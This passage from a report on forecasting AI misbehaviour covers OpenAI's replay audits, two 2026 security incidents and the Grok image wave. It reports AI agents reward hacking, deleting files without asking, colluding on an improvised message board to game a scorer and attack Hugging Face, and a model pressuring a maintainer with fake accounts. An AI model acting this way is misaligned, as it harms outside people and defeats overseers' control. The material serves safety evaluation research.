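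The simulation's failure to beat the previous rate also doesn't settle which method is better in general, because the score depends heavily on common behaviours. The simulation would have had the lower average penalty if fabricated facts had been left out of the score, but it would have done much worse if lying about tools had been left out instead.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing more than a final score, which would have made the copying error easy to miss. Few of the simulations of users, markets or fraud had a recorded prediction that could be so clearly shown to be wrong.

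### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the clearest example of what replay can find and what it can miss. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. They established after GPT-5.1's release that their audit, using conversations with GPT-5, would have found it beforehand. The old conversations only had to contain questions that prompted the new model to behave this way, not examples of the behaviour itself.

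For GPT-5.4, two releases later in the study, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Replay had therefore shown that the behaviour was possible but could not reliably estimate how common it would be. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new misalignment above a rate of about 3 per 100,000, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and almost certainly at least 10. The conclusion therefore holds only if the audit finds anything that occurs 10 times. The only evidence for that is calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

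### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can go wrong because users' requests change or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations with GPT-5.4. These contain the right requests, so any remaining difference from the real rate must come mainly from the environment, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it can use. They then measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing this run with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment.

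The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's replay used real users' conversations, but its worst errors came from running the model outside the finished product. An agent-based simulation of a chatbot also has to do this, so it could easily have similar errors as well as the crude simulated users of Facebook's WW, which ran on the real platform.

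The conversations contributed little error, which suggests that people's requests did not change much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at least in ways that affect these categories. That is reassuring for routine upgrades, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model that can do something substantially new. Misbehaviour rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a long period.

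### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may use hundreds of them in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers cannot safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues instead have another language model write the result that each tool would have returned. In tests on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, this simulator could use the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. If the new model repeats a command that the old model ran, the simulator can return the same result. If the new model runs a different command on the code, the simulator can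 often run that command on the copy.

OpenAI measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent when it had all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. OpenAI later reported a rate of 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the judge, so the simulation may look less convincing to a newer model.

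A convincing continuation does not guarantee an accurate misbehaviour rate, and the record of the original task helps less when the new model takes different steps. But some evidence suggests the rates are useful. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were roughly the same as in the real tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, says the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's staff used it for coding. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company then showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it stopped active processes and removed working files on three others without asking. However, the forecast was not wholly independent of the new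 model's use, because some replayed tasks came from staff already working with a near-final version.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Because the conversations are real, a model is unlikely to take them for a test. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or as a test. It labelled as tests 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations, 5.38 percent of the real ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of those from ordinary safety and capability tests. The ordinary tests often contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

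The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. They found such signs in 0.007 percent of simulated replies and 0.018 percent of real ones, compared with 26.8 percent in a set of tests for scheming. Reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model was similarly rare in simulated and real use, but appeared in more than 60 percent of replies in the alignment tests.

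This is a major advantage over simulations with invented users. OpenAI reports elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and models in a 2026 security exercise also suspected they were being tested. Still, the comparison had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a more capable model might notice the difference. A model could also suspect a test without writing that down.

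### Rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations and a developer replays 1 million. The probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A developer who replayed 1 million conversations would miss it about nine times out of ten. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to replay about 30 million, and the grader would still have to recognise the bad reply. Yet if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

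Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample conversations in which failures are more likely and then correct for the selection. If all the failures in the example occurred in the 1 percent of conversations that concern medicines, the developer could draw the whole million from those. It would then expect 10 failures instead of 0.1, and could divide the observed rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. This works only if the developer knows which conversations to sample. It could help measure a rare kind of misuse that is already known, but might miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

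### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would do better, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

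Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give more detail from a slightly larger set of models. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But 95 percent of the forecasts fell only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a single forecast could be badly wrong. The errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most connected with tools and longer tasks, unsurprisingly, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

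External researchers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

WildChat is probably weaker evidence about misuse than about ordinary errors, because people who know strangers will read their conversations have a reason not to plan a fraud in them. An outside researcher could use WildChat to roughly compare how models answer common requests, but would need other data to study determined adversaries.

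### Use after GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still described the method as experimental and acknowledged significant biases in some estimates. By July, the company considered it more thoroughly validated and used it to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. OpenAI now simulates both the old and the new model and compares the two simulated rates, so that errors common to both largely cancel.

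For hate, the simulation estimated a rate of 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both estimates were too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase. Cancelling errors in this way helps more with comparing models than with estimating rates, because to estimate a rate the developer still has to know how far off the simulation is.

OpenAI has not been able to check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because by July it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the later measurements. This makes the forecasts of little use as evidence. Changes in measurement probably also explain most of the apparent fall in harassment from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy, and in July it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the July simulation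 found no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

In September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on this forecast but, unlike the GPT-5.6 card, has no section on forecasting forbidden content in ChatGPT. The published forecasts have therefore moved away from ordinary users' requests, which are more relevant to misuse, and towards the model's own misbehaviour on coding tasks.

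All of these results come from OpenAI, which makes the models. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to assess the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Harmful requests that people already make

Replay has an advantage in studying misuse. In the fraud and influence simulations, researchers had to decide how many adversaries there were and what they would say. A random sample of real conversations contains harmful requests in users' own words, and about as often as they occur in the traffic sampled. It also includes clumsy, half-serious and ambiguous requests that a researcher writing an adversary's instructions might not think of. If a new model gives dangerous answers to such requests more often than the old one did, replay can show this before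 release.

In the earlier formula *H* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *d*, replay estimates the share of harmful attempts that the new model fulfils (*s*) but keeps the number of attempts per user (*a*) at the old model's level. If the new model fulfils half as large a share but users make three times as many attempts each, harm will rise by 50%, even if the estimate of *s* was correct.

Replay also ends with the new model's first reply, so it cannot show an adversary rewording a refused request or taking it to another company's model, as real adversaries have done. The old conversations do include some repeated attempts, so if a user tried three wordings before the older model complied, the new model may face all three. But the user reworded the request in response to the older model's refusals, and never wrote a fourth version, which might have worked on the new model.

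Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may well be true of average rates across ordinary conversations, but the result is weak evidence about persistent adversaries, who are too few to affect most averages.

The method also cannot reveal new misuse tactics, because somebody has already tried every tactic in the sample. The developer could find those tactics by reading the old conversations, without a new model. OpenAI used the audit to search only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour by the model, not for new ways people use it.

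### The conversations left out

The sample omits several kinds of traffic that are especially relevant to misuse. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and anything sent through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol also left out conversations that combined text with other media such as images, so a request to alter someone's photograph would be missing.

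People with something to hide have a reason to use temporary chats or withhold their data. Large operations are also likely to be missing, because an operation like the dating-app studio's needs automated access, such as through an API. The old conversations may therefore represent a curious teenager far better than a professional fraudster. OpenAI could replay API traffic where its agreements with customers allow it, but it would still see only the messages that reach its model, not the app, the victim or the payment.

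The forecasts also cover only the model, without OpenAI's other safeguards, such as separate software that blocks unsafe replies. OpenAI therefore expects fewer violations in actual use, as it notes in the GPT-5.5 card. To assess misuse, the developer would need to know which requests get past those safeguards, since adversaries put the most effort into finding such requests.

OpenAI therefore runs other tests alongside replay. In one, simulated users hold long and deliberately difficult conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and can respond to what it says. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rare comparison between this test and replay. With simulated users, the share of unsafe replies in mental health conversations fell from 18.0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 0.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay also predicted an improvement, but only of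 roughly 40 percent, from about 0.03 to 0.02 percent of replies. For self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose slightly with simulated users, from 13.2 to 14.4 percent, while replay showed no significant change.

Both methods predicted that mental health responses would improve, but their estimates of the improvement differed greatly. The estimates need not match, since simulated users who push the model towards failure create situations that are rare in ordinary use. A developer could use simulated users to look for failures that appear only when someone persists, and replay to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but neither method estimates how many people will persist.

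## Two 2026 security tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's replays endanger nobody because they stop after one reply or use tool results written by another model. In July 2026, two security tests gave models much more freedom, and in both, AI agents acted against real people or organisations. No user had asked for this, so it was model misbehaviour rather than misuse. The incidents still matter for forecasting misuse because they are rare evidence of what agents do when they can reach one another or the outside world.

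### How isolated agents formed a group

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

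Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found one that would have earned full marks. They kept looking because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, though OpenAI ran no such check.

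The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this mistake. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. A language model produced these counts, which the investigators did not have time to check closely.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also invented rules as they worked. When the board became crowded, two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes, and others later adopted the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so others could verify their messages.

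Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so only the other agents can use what the submission reveals about the scorer. Agents with little time left therefore volunteered for risky experiments, sometimes under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit them.

Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally, agents talked each other out of an action. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

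### What a test of one agent would have missed

A single-agent test would probably have revealed the willingness to cheat. In May, before the first of these message boards existed, an OpenAI agent given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around the block on its internet access. But no single-agent test could have shown agents recruiting one another or making sacrifices for the group.

It is less clear how much of what the group achieved came from working together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. However, it had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction. They also could not test the main model alone for comparison, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

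Contact between agents also makes rare behaviour matter more. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board. A developer who tests 20 agents separately has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it. Among 20,000 agents that share a system, about 20 would start a board, and even if only one did, the others could find and use it.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare, but agents had already improvised message boards in May and June, and some had started another about five hours before the main one. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. In one training run behind the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

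Nobody told these agents to conspire, whereas Ren and colleagues instructed their simulated fraudsters to deceive people and gave them a private channel. The OpenAI incident is therefore much better evidence that collusion can emerge without anyone planning it.

A test with thousands of agents also produces more evidence than people can easily read. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week after the event (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly very long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was assessing.

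### A government test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident later that month. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

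eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten. It had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so it acted out of bounds in 21 percent of them. The other models did so in 1 of 79 runs, or about 1 percent. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, though it could be partly due to the tasks if Mythos 5 attempted the two challenges in different proportions from the other models.

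Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It wanted to find out what the models could do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. But Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. The testers also had not told the agents not to manipulate people, because they had not realised that models with alignment training might need that instruction.

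Unsolvable tasks therefore contributed to both incidents. This was a flaw in the tests, but it made them more realistic in one respect, because real users also unknowingly set impossible tasks, such as when a file is missing or a password has expired. GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised deletions during coding work at OpenAI also followed a request it could not carry out.

Anthropic's tests before release had not suggested that Mythos 5 would stand out. Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. A model that behaves well in most situations can get an overall rating like this even if it behaves very badly in a few.

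### Replaying the incident

AISI then studied the behaviour in simulated copies of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, but these were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

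AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have cared whether the person was real, or it may not have believed the statement, which was untrue in the replay. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against the second explanation, but not conclusive, because a model may answer a question about harm differently from how it reasons in the middle of a task.

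Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This matters to developers because an improvement due to training should largely carry over to real use, while one that depends on awareness of the test may disappear.

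In a separate set of simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek. That is a large improvement, but it is open to the same doubt. Neither percentage predicts how often the models would take such actions in ordinary use, which seldom resembles a simulated cyberattack.

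A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. The replays support this advice for Mythos 5, which often had invalid reasons for believing it was in a simulation. The advice is harder to apply when the testers have told the model that nothing is real.

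Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of a willingness to harm real people, but stronger evidence that testers cannot assume a test environment is isolated from real systems.

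### Sealed tests and open ones

A perfectly sealed test would have prevented both July incidents, but it might also have kept the testers from discovering the behaviour. OpenAI's agents could find one another only through an internal service they shared, and Mythos 5 had to be able to reach a maintainer before it could try to deceive one. But a test with an open connection can cause the harm it is meant to detect. Facebook's WW reduced this risk by putting a layer of software between its bots and real users, though those bots were far less able than current models to look for a way around it.

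AISI's replays suggest that a test can reproduce this behaviour without a real victim, since Mythos 5 also attacked in the simulated copies. But AISI knew what to copy because the incident had already happened. Someone designing a sealed test beforehand would have had to think of including a software maintainer whom the model could pressure. Microsoft's hand-written list of dishonest sales tactics was also limited to what its writers thought of.

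A sealed test of many agents could allow more unexpected behaviour. The testers could provide a shared service that they monitor, imitations of outside websites, and some tasks with no solution, without telling the agents to cooperate or attack. If the agents organised themselves, the testers would see it without endangering anyone. The testers might still miss behaviour that depends on features of the real internet the test leaves out, and they would have to keep very capable agents from breaking out.

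AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and OpenAI is strengthening the isolation of its research systems. These changes should make accidents less likely, but the tests may also reveal less about how models behave when connected to the internet. Accidents can also reduce outside testing. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

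### From the test to the released product

About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by the time Wijk and colleagues published their report. Each model's share depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so the 5 percent figure does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better behaved.

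OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the product's second model, which reviews risky actions, and its system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the product's system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised systems outside its task by more than 99 percent. If so, a forecast based on the test alone could overstate the rate in the product more than a hundredfold.

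The danger from groups may not fall as steeply. In the earlier example, a hundredfold reduction would mean that one agent in 100,000 starts a message board. The chance of at least one agent doing so would fall from near certainty to about 18 percent among 20,000 agents sharing a system, but it would still be about 86 percent among 200,000. A developer that runs many connected agents therefore needs to test the group with the safeguards on, as well as measure how much the safeguards improve a single agent.

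The Mythos 5 test was closer to the product in that both lacked some safeguards. AISI ran the test without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into the related public model, Fable 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations doing defensive security work. AISI says its test conditions do not reflect commercial use, so the 21 percent rate is not a forecast for these customers. However, if the model behaves the same way for them, Fable 5's classifiers will not be there to stop it.

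Tests without safeguards are more directly relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker who bypasses a product's safeguards is using something closer to the tested model. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately. The Hugging Face incident makes that threat credible, but we can't use it to estimate how many attackers will try this or how often a released product's safeguards will stop them.

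## The wave of sexualised images made with Grok in early 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking the chatbot Grok to undress them. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same thread. Anyone with an X account could join this wave of misuse, whereas attackers need some skill to direct groups of AI agents. The company xAI makes Grok and owns X. There is no public record of a simulation that tried to forecast the wave, but the case can still be used to examine what such a simulation would have needed to contain and whether xAI would have learned anything new from it.

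### From a new feature to two open investigations

Fortune (2026) traces the problem to Grok Imagine, an image generator that xAI launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. The Quint reports that requests to show people in less clothing increased on 27 December and numbered in the hundreds by 30 December. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December.

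On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

X limited image requests to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would stop Grok's account from depicting real people in revealing clothing. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website.

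Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

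Neither investigation had produced a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against X. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Commission's case as pending on 3 December.

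Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that lack adequate technical safeguards against making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### Where the figure of three million comes from

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, these figures give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

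The sample is so large that sampling error hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. It matters more for the images of children, where sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image is a larger source of uncertainty. CCDH counted anyone shown in underwear or swimwear, for example, whether or not the person had consented, so Musk's picture of himself would count. The 3 million is an estimate of all sexualised images, so the number made without consent must be somewhat lower.

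Other researchers used different definitions and periods. Conger and colleagues had AI models classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They counted only women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images for the non-profit AI Forensics. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied public conversations after X introduced its restrictions. It counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

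| Study | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

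The definition in the spring was much stricter, so the figures do not show that the restrictions cut the abuse from 65 to 3 percent. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. There is better evidence that people were making fewer images of any kind. In late December at least a quarter of the messages that mentioned Grok asked for an image, according to Bouchaud, while in the spring Grok produced an image in only 2.5 percent of sampled conversations. These two figures are not fully comparable either, since the first counts requests for images and the second counts conversations in which Grok produced one.

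### Why the platform mattered as much as the model

People could make such images long before Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a 4chan board where some users request them and others supply them. Fontana and colleagues divide the older process into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph of the victim, making the image in private, and distributing it elsewhere. On X, one public reply did all of this, because the model made the image and the platform supplied both the photograph and an audience that often included the victim.

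Replying to strangers in this way was already normal on X. Bouchaud found that 95.3 percent of messages mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were to someone else's post. Most of these messages had nothing to do with undressing anyone. People also use Grok to check facts and settle arguments.

Anyone reading the thread could also see from each public result that the request worked and how to word it. This probably encouraged imitation, but the evidence is circumstantial. The new feature came two days before Musk's picture, and press coverage followed within days, so the fourteenfold increase could have several causes. X could separate these causes by comparing users who happened to see such an image with similar users who did not, but it has not published that analysis.

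### A small model of imitation

The following model illustrates how imitation can affect a forecast. Its numbers are invented and not fitted to data from X. Suppose each public misuse prompts *R* further ones on average, each of those prompts *R* more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, one starting case leads to an expected total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

| *R* | Total cases | Total if *R* is 0.01 higher | Increase |
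|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 25 | 25% |

If *R* is exactly 1, each case leads to one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. If *R* is above 1, the wave tends to grow. With *R* at 1.2, the twentieth round of imitation contains about 38 cases on average and the fortieth about 1,470. A chain may still die out early by chance. Real waves eventually slow when people lose interest or the company intervenes, so the final total depends mostly on when that happens.

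A researcher who estimates *R* at 0.90 when it is 0.95 is off by only about 5 percent, but will forecast 10 cases instead of 20. Simulated people are not nearly accurate enough to prevent such errors. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best-informed simulations exaggerated the effects almost fivefold.

The model is more useful for comparing designs. *R* equals the number of people who see each image, times the share of them who then make their own request, times the share of requests that the chatbot publicly fulfils. If 300 people see each image, one in 200 of them makes a request, and Grok publicly fulfils 60 percent of requests, *R* is 300 × 1/200 × 0.6 = 0.9.

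If better safeguards reduce the share of fulfilled requests from 60 to 40 percent, *R* falls to 0.6 and the total falls from 10 to 2.5. Cutting compliance by a third therefore prevents three-quarters of the harm. The formula *H* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *d* would predict a fall of only a third, because it treats the number of attempts per user, *a*, as fixed, whereas here each success leads to more attempts.

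Sending results privately would also lower *R*, since fewer people would see them. A developer can tell this without knowing any of the three numbers, as long as the change doesn't raise either of the other two. A developer can identify other risky choices the same way, such as letting users summon the chatbot under a stranger's photograph or recommending the results to more people.

However, not all repetition is imitation, since someone can make a second request because the first one succeeded, without seeing anyone else's results. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. Of these users, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 percent. If repeats that don't depend on imitation made up half of an *R* of 0.9, making results private would lower *R* to 0.45, leaving a total of 1.8 cases per starting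 case. Imitation may have mattered more in January, when the feature was new and at first free.

### What a simulation would have needed

xAI could have shown that the harm was possible without a simulated population, by having one tester post a photograph from one account and ask Grok to alter it from another. Ofcom announced similar testing in February, after the wave. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers planned to use accounts and devices it controlled to audit how X and Grok behaved.

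To forecast the spread, a simulation would also have needed users who could see and copy one another's results, and pictures that appeared under the victims' own posts. The simulated social media populations described earlier have feeds and imitation, but researchers built them to study posts, reposts and follows. They would also need users willing to humiliate a stranger for fun, and a language model trained to refuse harmful requests may simulate such people poorly.

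The wording of the requests would also be hard to simulate. Fontana and colleagues found that 75 percent of the abusive conversations combined two or more kinds of change, such as a different outfit and a different pose. Some users added a picture of a costume instead of describing it. Many of these requests look harmless unless you know whose photograph they apply to, so a simulation with only blunt requests would overestimate how well a filter works.

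The simulation would also have to include the company. Musk's post made the trend look like a joke that the platform's owner enjoyed, and few modellers would have given the owner that role. X also had a commercial reason to hesitate to act. On 6 January, its head of product wrote that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images. Threat reports describe organised influence operations, but most people in Fontana and colleagues' data appear only once, so banning a few large accounts would have left much of the abuse in place.

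Staged release tests a feature on real people, but it can give a badly misleading estimate of *R* when misuse spreads by imitation. Suppose *R* would be 0.95 if everyone had the feature, and the company first gives it to a random tenth of users. Only a tenth of the people who see an image can copy it, so *R* falls to 0.095 and each starting case leads to about 1.1 cases in total, including itself, instead of 20. The company would underestimate the spread after full release unless it corrected for the people who saw the images but could not yet make their own.

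### What people already knew

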